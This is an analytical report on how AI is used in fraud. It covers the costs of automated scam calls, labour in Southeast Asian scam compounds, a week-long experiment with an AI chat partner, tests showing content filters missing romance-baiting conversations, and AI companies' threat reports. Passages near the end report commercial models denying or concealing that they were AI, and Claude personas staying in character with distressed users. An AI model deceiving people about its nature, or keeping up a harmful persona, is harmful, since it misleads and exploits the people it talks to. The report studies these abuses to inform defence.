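ATHR's control panel showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions when Abnormal AI captured it. These figures suggest a working operation, but the panel did not show how many of the interactions the AI had handled, and human operators can use the same product. Abnormal AI does not report how many victims there were or how much they lost. It also sells protection against emails of this kind, which gives it a reason to take the threat seriously and to want others to. Group-IB's account of a phishing kit with an automated caller is similar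 evidence. Both companies describe what criminals can buy in much more detail than what happened to the people called.

In police cases with real victims and losses, criminals usually use AI for something other than conducting the call. In September 2026, Greek police broke up a gang that had used AI to clone the voices of victims' relatives, according to Skai.gr's *ΕΛ.ΑΣ.: Εξαρθρώθηκε σπείρα που χρησιμοποιούσε AI για να κλωνοποιεί φωνές συγγενών* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reported that American prosecutors had charged three people over a fraud that cost companies nearly $130 million. Both cases involve impersonating particular people, which a human criminal can do with a synthetic voice while running the conversation personally.

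International police bodies make broader claims. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) warns that, in cybercrime generally, AI increasingly lets criminals commit crimes without taking a direct part in them. Interpol has gone further, stating that "AI agents" can conduct the entire fraud process, according to Irish Examiner's *Interpol*. This statement is little evidence about phone calls, because the stages Interpol lists are those of extortion by hacking: researching victims, gathering their login details, breaking into computer systems, choosing the most valuable data and writing ransom demands.

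Even a scam centre's internal data may not show whether AI conducts its calls. 404 Media's *‘AI Call Center Software’ Is Powering a Scam Call Center* drew on a cache of one centre's data, which showed that the scammers were using a legitimate company's call-centre software. The software had AI features, including one that detects when a call has gone to voicemail, but it was unclear whether the scammers used any of them. Voicemail detection would only help human callers get through more calls.

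Counts of robocalls do not show how many scam calls are automated conversations either. The term covers calls that play a recorded message as well as calls that use an artificial voice, and a recording cannot answer questions. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of unwanted international calls, describes how researchers collect such calls with honeypots, which are groups of phone numbers set up to answer unknown callers. One such project analysed about three million calls. To count automated scam conversations, researchers would need lines that talk back long enough to show whether the caller can reply.

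## What automation does to the cost of fraud

On average, a scammer makes money from a contact when the chance of success multiplied by the takings is greater than the cost of the contact:

p × L > c

Here p is the share of contacts that end in a theft, L is the average amount stolen per victim, and c is the cost of one contact, successful or not.

Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that a scam call by ViKing, their experimental system, cost $0.39 in 2024. If the average victim loses $500, the scammer breaks even with one success in about 1,300 calls. One victim in 1,000 calls would bring a profit of $110, while one in 2,000 would mean a loss of $280.

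The $0.39 is the average cost of a 109-second conversation with someone who had agreed to take the call. Many people hang up on a cold call within seconds, and those calls cost less. The figure leaves out the $1.15 monthly rent for each phone number, which hardly matters to a scammer who makes hundreds of calls from it.

### The price of a success in the laboratory

Figueiredo and colleagues also put the cost of a successful call at between $0.50 and $1.16. They divided the cost of a call, $0.385 before rounding, by the success rates in their experiment, which were 77% without a warning and 33% with the strongest warning.

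These figures do not apply to real victims, because paid volunteers were giving away invented secrets and nobody had to turn those secrets into money. If one real call in 1,000 succeeded, at $0.385 per call, each success would cost $385.

The break-even calculation gives little support to the suggestion that warnings might deter criminals by making each successful scam up to 2.3 times as expensive. A scam that takes $500 from a victim is almost as attractive when each success costs $1.16 as when it costs $0.50.

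Fang and colleagues, whose agent operated real websites during the call, reported model charges of $0.12 to $2.51 per completed scam, counting only successful runs. The bank transfer cost $2.51 and succeeded once in five attempts, so if the failed attempts cost as much, each completed transfer cost about $12.50, even with a gullible victim.

### People and software by the hour

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients, uses average pay of $34.55 an hour in the United States and $5.47 in Russia, the source of more spam email than any other country. These figures are a useful starting point for estimating the cost of a human caller.

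At those wages, and with ViKing's phone charges added, a 109-second call costs about $1.08 with an American caller and $0.20 with a Russian one. If victims lose $500 on average, the American breaks even at one success in about 460 calls and the Russian at one in about 2,500. ViKing broke even at one in 1,300, so it was cheaper than the American but more expensive than the Russian.

That comparison assumes the caller talks without a break. In practice, a worker is also paid while the phone rings unanswered, but most software charges stop when the call ends. A caller on the Russian wage would have cost more than ViKing if they spent less than about half the working day in conversation.

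Software has since become cheaper. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1, a voice model, with separate charges for any tools and for the language model behind the voice. Twilio (2026), the phone service that ViKing used, charges $0.014 a minute for calls to local US numbers, and Plivo's *Voice Pricing* lists $0.0115.

ElevenLabs also charges for voice agents by the length of the call, with a 95% discount for silences longer than ten seconds, and passes on the cost of the language model separately, according to its page *How much does ElevenAgents cost?*. The page doesn't give a rate per minute, but *ElevenLabs Pricing in 2026*, a guide from another AI company, HappyRobot, lists $0.08 per minute once customers have used up the minutes in their plan.

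The table compares the cost of an hour of conversation, including phone charges. The GPT-Live-1 estimate assumes that the language model handles as much text as ViKing's did. Processing that text would add between one cent and one dollar an hour, depending on the OpenAI model.

| Who does the talking | Cost of one hour of conversation |
|---|---|
| A person on the average US wage | $35.39 |
| ViKing, at 2024 prices | $12.68 |
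| A person on the average Russian wage | $6.31 |
| GPT-Live-1, at late 2026 prices | $3.85 to $4.84 |

On these figures, software used to cost twice as much as the Russian caller and now costs less, even if that caller spends all their working time talking. A call as long as ViKing's would now cost about $0.12 with the cheapest of the language models. If each successful call brought in $500, the scammer would break even with one success in about 4,200 calls.

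These prices apply to customers in good standing. A provider that notices the fraud can close the account, and the scammer then has to pay for a new one or run a free model on rented computers.

### Why calls get cheaper more slowly than models

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). The cost of a scam call may fall much more slowly, because the language model accounts for only part of it.

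The language model accounted for a small part of ViKing's cost. Of the 38.5 cents for each scam call, 27.7 cents (72%) paid for synthetic speech, 3.2 cents for the phone line and 1.1 cents for transcription. The remaining 6.5 cents went to the language model, so even a free model would have cut the cost of a call only to 32 cents. The model's true share was probably even smaller, because the same accounting put its cost at nearly 12 cents a call over the whole experiment, while OpenAI billed less than 5 cents a call.

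Prices have since changed at very different rates. Providers charge for text by the token, a short piece of text. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's current flagship models, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At those prices, the text in a ViKing call would cost about 0.03 cents.

The price of speech has also fallen, but by much less. ViKing's transcription and synthetic speech cost about 16 cents per minute of call, roughly three times the price of GPT-Live-1. At Epoch AI's rate, the price would have fallen 169-fold in two years. Some speech prices have not fallen. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 costs $32 per million tokens of incoming audio, the same as the first version in OpenAI's *gpt-realtime* listing, although a smaller version now costs $10.

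Phone charges have not changed either. An April 2024 copy of Twilio's *Programmable Voice Pricing* lists the same $0.014 a minute as the current page. Twilio has to pay the networks that carry its calls, and better AI does not lower those fees. Phone charges now make up about a quarter of the cost of the $0.12 call, compared with a twelfth for ViKing.

The cost of scams in which software also operates a website may fall faster. Most of the $2.51 for the bank transfer paid for the model to read the code of the bank's web pages, and the price of having a model read text has dropped sharply.

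### Why scammers used to screen out sceptics

Sending a million emails has long cost almost nothing, but until recently a person had to deal with the replies. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why scammers kept telling a story so well known that most people laughed at it. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country, although the scammers could have claimed to be from Portugal or New Jersey.

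Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the absurd story saved labour. People who recognise the scam delete the email, so the scammer spends no time on them. If someone believes a better story for two weeks and then backs out, the scammer has wasted two weeks of correspondence. A more plausible email would probably bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but the scammer would lose more on those who never paid than the extra victims brought in.

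In Herley's model, some people will pay if a scammer works on them and the rest never will. The scammer can't be sure which are which, but some look more promising than others. Working on everybody is profitable if the share who will pay exceeds C ÷ (G + C), where C is the cost of working on one person and G is the net gain from a victim. This is the same break-even calculation in another form, because G + C is what the victim hands over. When too few people will pay, the scammer does better to approach only the most promising and leave many potential victims alone.

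Suppose that 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 would each lose $100 to a certain scam. The scammer is a fairly good judge: given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, he picks the right one 90% of the time. Herley calculated whom such a scammer should approach at different ratios of gain to cost. Applied to this town, Herley's calculations give these results:

| | Conversation costs $10 | Conversation costs $1 |
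|---|---|---|
| Victims | 340 | 818 |
| People approached who pay nothing | about 1,300 | about 18,000 |
| Scammer's profit | about $17,700 | about $63,000 |

The town and the prices are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. When conversation becomes cheaper, the scammer also contacts people who seem less likely to pay, and some of them do. In this example, the number of victims rises about 2.4 times, while the number of people who are contacted but lose no money rises 14 times. Those people have more reason to distrust the next stranger who calls.

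Automation also makes smaller thefts profitable. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer who spends $10 per conversation needs to take more than $10,000 from the average victim to profit. At $0.39 per conversation the threshold is $390, and at $0.12 it is $120.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied Herley's argument to language models in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023). They pointed out that scams run by people are limited by the work of persuading those who reply, not by the number of replies. They expected that scammers who leave that work to a chatbot would no longer need an absurd story to drive sceptics away, and could use a subtler, more flexible one that far more people would believe. In the Complex Systems episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar likewise expects more sophisticated cons against people who assumed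 they were safe because they could recognise the Nigerian prince scam. Both predictions are based on economic reasoning rather than counts of victims.

Cheap conversation also makes it easier for scammers to specialise. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer can profitably reach 34% of the people who would fall for a single scam. When Herley divided the same people into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different scam, that share dropped to about 2%, because finding the members of such small groups cost too much. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes a similar limit in hacking, where tailoring an attack to each victim has traditionally taken too much human work. If the cost of an approach fell 20-fold, Herley's scammer could again reach about 34% of each group. A scam aimed at one small immigrant community, in its own language, might then be profitable.

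Lower costs also help beginners. Herley considered a scammer who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that the scammer has found no victim. In that case, the scammer has lost $20,000 and still doesn't know whether the scheme is hopeless or just unlucky. At $0.12 an attempt, the same 1,000 failures cost $120, so the scammer can afford to continue and learn from the results which people are worth approaching.

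Automation also weakens one of Herley's suggested defences. Some volunteers pose as victims to waste scammers' time, and Herley calculated that adding plausible decoys could sharply reduce the number of real victims. But a decoy who keeps a voice agent talking for an hour costs the scammer only about $4.

### Costs that remain

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that insiders from scam centres in Southeast Asia said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to models.

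The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but it is plausible for text scams. The bosses pay far less than an average wage and trap workers in debt by overcharging them for basic amenities, and one worker can keep dozens of chats going at once. But the bosses have to house, feed and guard these workers and secure protection from local authorities, and the same paper elsewhere describes the human model as expensive. The interviews also took place before the prices of late 2026. The insiders' claim is least likely to hold for phone calls, because a worker can conduct only one at a time.

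Criminals also pay for things that a language model can't supply, whether a person or a model does the talking. The insiders described buying identities for $70 to $100 to set up dating and social media profiles. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200. Date Bait, the fake escort service, had to pay for its adverts. These costs can exceed the cost of conversation. If a $100 identity lasts for 200 contacts before the platform closes the account, it adds $0.50 to each contact, which is more than the cost of a whole ViKing call.

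Criminals also face costs after the theft. Herley noted that they can steal passwords by the million, but to empty bank accounts they must recruit and manage money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on. In the scam centres, senior staff handle both the final extraction of money from victims and the laundering, and insiders considered this work too important to leave to software.

The break-even sum can include these costs:

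p × (L − k) > c + a

Here k is what the criminal pays to collect and launder the money from each victim, and a is the cost of accounts, advertising and contact lists for each person approached. Suppose that mules and launderers keep $150 of every $500, and that accounts and lists add $0.20 to a $0.12 call. The scammer then needs one success in about 1,100 calls to break even, instead of one in 4,200. These amounts are invented, but they show how much counting only the price of the call can understate the cost of the fraud.

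Laundering can also limit the size of an operation. A gang whose money mules can move 50 payments a week gains little from software that could persuade 500 people, unless it finds more mules or targets the richest victims.

### Estimates of profit

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* contains the most detailed attempt to calculate how much AI adds to criminals' profits. The researchers emailed 101 volunteers, and about 54% clicked the link whether an AI system or a human expert had written the message. The AI system cost about four cents per email. Doing the same work by hand, including researching the recipient, took about 34 minutes per email.

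The researchers measured the time saved and the click rate, but their profit estimates depend on two figures they had to borrow. They took the average gain from a successful theft, $136, from industry estimates. For the share of clicks that lead to a theft, they used the rates at which legitimate advertisers turn clicks into sales, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%.

A scammer in the United States who uses AI ends up either $11 an hour worse off or $310 an hour better off than in an average job, depending on which rate is right. A scammer on Russian wages would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of developing the system. The researchers say their profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

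AI was more profitable than human labour at every rate tested, so that comparison is more reliable than the profit figures. But it applies to emails that need only a click, and a scam that needs a long conversation has other costs.

Industry claims that AI makes scams several times more profitable need at least as much caution. Comparing the takings of criminals who use AI with those of criminals who don't doesn't show that AI raised their profits, because the larger and richer gangs may simply have adopted AI first. Calculating profit also requires knowing what the gangs spent on staff, accounts and laundering, which criminals don't publish. Herley warned in 2012 that widely circulated estimates of criminals' earnings were little better than speculation.

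## Scams built on weeks of conversation

Romance-baiting scammers can take weeks or months to reach the theft, and they spend most of that time chatting with the victim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which first appeared in December 2025, gives the most detailed account of how they divide the work. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

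### Hook, line and sinker

The researchers call the three stages of the scam the hook, the line and the sinker.

The scam begins with the hook, in which low-level workers send large numbers of opening messages, such as texts that seem to have reached a wrong number, and drop the people who look unpromising. A Malaysian survivor who had worked in Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, said workers had to learn each person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. Workers then move the remaining targets to an encrypted messaging app, where dating sites' safeguards don't apply. Some also persuade targets to delete their dating apps, supposedly as a sign of commitment. A Chinese survivor said the real reason was that the scammers would soon be using different accounts on those apps.

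During the "line" stage, low-level workers write to the victim every day and build an affectionate relationship. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Few men would ask about that business, and a woman with her own money would not seem to be after theirs. Managers supplied scripts to copy and paste, and trained workers to give the victim "emotional value". Over time, the worker reveals that the invented character knows a lot about investing.

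One victim's account shows how scammers use the extra time. The victim refused to invest for a long while, telling the scammer it was risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution and apologised for causing any discomfort. Later he suggested that the victim help manage his own account instead, and began talking about moving to the same city and building a life together. A caller with only a few minutes must overcome such an objection at once, but this scammer could agree with it and return to the subject another day.

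In the sinker stage, senior scammers take over and extract the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers like this. The senior scammers introduce the victim to a fake investment platform, show early profits and often allow a small withdrawal of real money to convince the victim that the platform works. Then they press for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw those, the scammers invent fees, freeze the account or blame "system errors", and they keep making demands until the victim runs out of money or gives up. Gangs reserve this stage for their most skilled people because one mistake can waste weeks of work.

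### The people who do the chatting

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the hook and line stages of the scam. About 260 people held scripted conversations, leaving about 40 for the sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical work. The researchers based these figures on insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by survivors, and staffing data that the division's personnel staff confirmed.

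The paper's summary presents the 87% as a share of scam labour in general, but evidence from one division can't support so broad a claim. The figure also counts workers rather than tasks. Software that can write most of a worker's messages can't necessarily replace the worker, who may have to appear on video or notice that a target has become suspicious.

Many of these workers are prisoners. At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to estimates in a UN human rights report described in *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026). Recruiters lured people from at least 66 countries, often with promises of ordinary jobs. Once they arrived, managers confiscated their passports, imposed debts on them and punished them for missing quotas. A Sri Lankan survivor described being held for hours in a "water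 prison" after missing monthly targets. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Some people worked up to 19 hours a day.

The 300,000 also include people who took the work willingly, and their share may be growing. Le (2026) reports in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* that recruiters on Telegram increasingly seem to fill jobs with applicants instead of trafficking victims. Some applicants post CVs listing the languages they speak, the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed.

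Scam operations are also becoming smaller and more scattered. Cambodia began a crackdown in July 2025 and announced in August 2026 that no scam compounds remained in the country. According to Le, many bosses had moved to hotels and apartments, or abroad. In October 2026, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen over romance scams run from a hotel the group had rented since June. The police put the takings at nearly $2 million. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, estimates that a 15-person operation there would cost less than $4,000 to start, because criminals can buy scripts, contact databases and money laundering as services.

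*Love, Lies, and Language Models* predicts that pressure on the compounds will push gangs towards automation, because software needs no dormitories and leaves police no site to raid. That may still happen, but so far many gangs have moved their people instead. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, used satellite images to identify at least 25 new compounds built inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border the previous autumn.

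### AI in the compounds

From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample, but since all of them reported using ChatGPT, the practice was very likely common.

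In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a 26-year-old Kenyan named Okindo describes working in a large room with hundreds of other forced labourers in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. He says many of them used the free version of ChatGPT to write their messages to Americans.

Some gangs buy more specialised software. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the security research group C4ADS, examines two sets of commercial tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One product combined conversations from 15 messaging and social media platforms, generated automatic replies and kept records that let one scammer pass a target to another. A second translated more than 100 languages and included a role-playing chatbot, which could help a worker with little education pose as a specialist.

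A third product used AI to monitor the workers themselves, taking random screenshots of their desktops and generating reports on their behaviour. It also tracked changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies, which Di Girolamo thinks probably helped managers judge whether workers were meeting their quotas. Much of this evidence comes from the software's code and advertising, so it is a better guide to what the tools could do than to how much difference they made.

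Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he used software built on American AI models. ABC News reports that he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each target fall in love. He chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show he targeted about 50,000 people in one month.

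That is about 1,700 people a day, so most can have received little more than an opening message. The software evidently helped one worker contact a very large number of people. Koorimannil's records don't show how many of the 50,000 replied, formed an attachment or lost money. According to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), the investigation as a whole drew on interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers, and on tens of thousands of leaked files.

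### A week with a human and a model

None of the insiders in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* knew of a gang that had fully automated these scams. To test whether software could do this, the researchers had 22 people each chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. One was a person and the other was an AI system built on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The participants believed they were taking part in a study of online relationships and that both partners were human.

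The AI system had separate parts for writing replies, summarising earlier days and restarting a conversation that had gone quiet. It also delayed its messages and made them look more like casual texting. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, though they offered friendship rather than romance. The conversations began with everyday subjects and became more personal. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

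Participants then filled in questionnaires about each partner. Their overall trust was higher for the AI (p = 0.007, meaning that if people trusted both equally, a gap at least this large would arise less than once in 100 such experiments). The AI also scored significantly higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection. Its scores were higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but not significantly.

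The AI persuaded ten of the 22 participants (46%) to install its app, while the human partners persuaded four (18%). The paper calls the difference significant but reports no test. Every participant received both requests, so whether the difference is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, and chance could easily explain the difference.

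Even if the difference was real, the apps might have caused it. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app and said it had helped improve the app, so installing it was a small favour to a friend. To separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the request, the researchers could have had half the humans recommend the productivity app and half the AI partners recommend the game.

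The human partners were also beginners. They worked at the first author's university, chatted as part of their normal duties and had six hours of training. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, the desperation of forced labour. But a real scammer may also be exhausted and writing to 100 people at once, so a professional might have beaten the AI or done worse than the university staff.

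Ten of the 32 people who enrolled for the main experiment withdrew before the end. The researchers attribute this to a lack of time or interest, not distress. But if some of the ten lost interest because they found the AI dull or odd, the remaining 22 would give too favourable a picture of it. Counting all ten as people who would have refused both apps lowers the rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the humans.

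Other features of the experiment probably made people more trusting of both partners. The partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so a request to install an app came from someone who appeared to be linked to a university. Participants had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. A real target can ignore the first message or stop replying on the second day, and the experiment could not measure how often that would happen.

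The AI's main advantage may have been the attention it gave participants, who sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. One called the AI partner "a very good listener", and another described the companionship as "almost addictive". A human partner who replied as often and as warmly might have earned just as much trust. That possibility makes little difference to a gang, because a worker handling 100 chats cannot give each target as much attention as software can.

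A few participants suspected the AI, but nearly all of them eventually decided it was human. It once forgot a participant's name and sometimes introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but that doesn't explain why participants chose the right partner of the two. The conversations must have contained clues that people noticed, or at least remembered, without acting on them.

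Asking the partner directly would not have helped. In a separate test, the researchers gave the same role to three commercial models and asked each one whether it was AI in five different ways, 20 times per wording. The models did not identify themselves as AI in any of the 300 answers.

The experiment is good evidence that in 2025 software could keep up a week-long friendship with people who had no reason to expect a machine, but much weaker evidence that software does this better than an experienced scammer.

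### Testing the content filters

The researchers also tested three filters that developers can use to screen conversations: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons, they had a model write 250 romance-baiting conversations instead of sending real victims' messages to these services. Each conversation covered seven days of the hook and the line, and three experts on these scams checked 40% of them for realism. For comparison, the researchers tested the same number of ordinary chats, tax scams and online shopping scams. A conversation counted as flagged if any message in it set off the filter.

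| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper reports that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting conversations, although its table shows that they flagged some. The researchers read the flagged conversations and found that every flag was for something unrelated to the scam. In one, OpenAI's filter classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

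OpenAI's filter still flagged romance-baiting conversations 47 times as often as ordinary chats, perhaps partly because of their length. At 30 to 50 turns a day, each romance-baiting conversation had at least 210 turns, any one of which could cause a false alarm.

The result is most informative about Llama Guard, which caught nearly all the tax scams and so can recognise some kinds of fraud. The other two filters mainly look for abusive or otherwise harmful language, and they also missed every scam of the other two types. All three were tested on model-written text that left out the sinker, the stage when someone asks for money. Before that stage, each message can look like ordinary friendliness.

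### What the AI companies found

AI companies can see how some of these operations work because the scammers are their customers. The cases they have published range from people using AI as a writing aid to software conducting nearly all the conversation.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. Its sellers offered access to several companies' models and advertised Anthropic's model, Claude, as the one with high emotional intelligence. A user could ask the bot, for example, to write a compliment for a target. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, and if each of them used it to write to dozens of people, the number of targets could have been far higher.

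In the Poipet network, which OpenAI reported in July 2026, people also conducted the conversations with AI's help. Some scammers began with romance and moved on to investments in cryptocurrency or gold, as in the scams the insiders described, while others ran gambling scams. The network also used ChatGPT to make adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits, much like the offers that have drawn people into forced labour.

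"Date Bait", the fake escort service, automated more of the work by combining a chatbot with human operators. On Telegram, the "receptionist" eventually handed each man to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". Once a man had sent as much as he could, they blocked him. OpenAI found that the operation had separate departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, and tracked how each performed. The compounds divide labour in a similar way, but in this operation a chatbot did some of the junior work.

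The most automated case is a network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic described in September 2026. A studio in China advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Chatting with all 25,000 on the same day would have taken 250 workers with Koorimannil's load of 100 conversations each, roughly the number of people who did the chatting in the Myanmar division.

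The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They made the apps seem genuine by doing things the personas could not, such as appearing live on video. When they texted, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Scam gangs in Southeast Asia also need real people for video calls. Le found a Telegram advert offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a night-shift job in Pakistan. A Cambodian analyst associates this type of job with attractive women hired to make video calls in romance scams.

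According to Anthropic, no single conversation on the dating apps revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning mentioned possible harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but its replies stayed in character.

These apps show that a business can automate the conversation stage almost completely, which none of the insiders had reported a year or so earlier. But the apps made their money from the conversation itself. Users paid for credits to keep matching and messaging, so no senior scammer had to talk them into a fake investment. It remains unproven that software can lead a victim through to a theft of tens of thousands of dollars.

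The four cases are hard to compare by size, because the companies counted different things.

| Case | Who wrote to the targets | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot, August 2025 | Scammers, with AI drafting messages | Over 10,000 monthly users of the bot |
| Date Bait, February 2026 | A chatbot, human operators and automated replies | Probably hundreds of victims a month |
| Poipet network, July 2026 | Scammers, with AI drafting and translating | Possibly hundreds of targets |
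| Dating apps, September 2026 | Mostly AI personas, with some paid workers | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |

### Reaching the right people

Better conversation helps a scammer only after somebody has replied. OpenAI believes that how a scam reaches its targets matters significantly to its success, however much AI the scammers use. In Date Bait, the targeted adverts appear to have been a key source of responses, and who saw them may have mattered more than the AI-written text.

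Some of OpenAI's evidence for this comes from covert political campaigns. In one, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some accounts were more popular. Social media posts are a poor guide to how scammers court victims in private, and OpenAI calls its evidence on scams fragmentary. It also has an interest in concluding that its product was not decisive. Still, the seven-day experiment gives no reason to reject the argument, because the researchers supplied the participants and told them to keep chatting.

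Nobody outside these operations knows how much they took. OpenAI's estimates of the money taken and of the number of Date Bait's victims rest mainly on the scammers' own unverified messages, and workers who face punishment for missing a quota have a reason to exaggerate. The messages suggested that Date Bait was making thousands of dollars a day. In the Poipet case, OpenAI saw references to individual victims who had lost thousands.

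Some figures in the scammers' files are not losses, such as the "kill" value in Date Bait's daily reports, which was the amount the scammers hoped to collect from each target at the end. The reported dollar value of a demand can also be wrong. One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, but it was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of early 2026.

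## Who is susceptible and how criminals find them

A susceptible person is someone more likely than others to fall for a scam or suffer harm from one, because of lasting traits or present circumstances. Older people are the usual example, and as a group they lose a great deal of money. That alone doesn't show whether criminals approach them more, deceive them more often or take more from each victim. A person's expected loss in a year depends on all three:

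n × p × L

Here n is the number of approaches. As before, p is the share that succeed and L is the average amount stolen. A student who loses $100 to fake online shops five times a year and a pensioner with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 both have an expected loss of $500, but they need different protection.

### What complaints show about age

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects fraud complaints and asks people their age. Older people report larger losses. The table combines 2024 figures from the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) and from AARP, an organisation for older Americans. It also shows the complaints that a son, daughter, carer or other person filed for the victim.

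| Age of victim | Median reported loss | Share of reports filed by somebody else | Median loss in those reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | about $417 | 2.4% | $549 |
| 70 to 79 | $1,000 | 5.7% | $5,000 |
| 80 and over | $1,650 | 15.8% | $6,000 |

A daughter is more likely to report a fraud that took her father's savings than one that took $50. People who need help reporting a fraud may also be the easiest to defraud. Reports made on a victim's behalf therefore raise the median loss for the oldest victims, but they probably don't account for the whole gap between them and younger victims.

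In 2025, 6% of loss reports from older adults (60 and over, by the FTC's definition) were for more than $100,000, and these accounted for 70% of the total amount they reported losing, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026). Relative to their numbers in the population, older adults reported losses of this size almost twice as often as younger adults did in 2024. One reason is that they have more to steal. Novak notes that Americans aged about 62 to 80 hold roughly half of the country's wealth.

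However, older adults filed fewer loss reports per head in 2024 than people aged 18 to 59. A report by another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also states that people in their 20s lose money to fraud more often than people in their 70s, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). Both findings may come from the same complaints.

Most fraud reports from older people mention no loss. In 2025, the FTC received 469,597 fraud reports from people who gave their age as 60 or over, and about 123,000 of those reports mentioned a loss, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report a failed attempt, or both. They may also receive more attempts, but this can't be determined from complaints alone.

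Whether older or younger adults are more likely to report losing money depends on the type of fraud. In 2024, older adults were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to tech support scams, nearly three times as likely for prize and lottery scams, and 39% more likely for romance scams. They were less likely to report losses from online shopping, job and investment scams, although they lost more money to investment scams than to any other type.

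Fake support services and fake romances depend on conversation, which software can now produce. Older adults' median loss was much higher when a scam began with a phone call ($2,210) than when it began on social media ($650), and people over 80 reported more losses from calls than from any other kind of contact. Cheap automated calls could therefore be especially harmful to the oldest people. The FTC's latest report has no data on AI, so we can't yet tell from the complaints whether this is happening.

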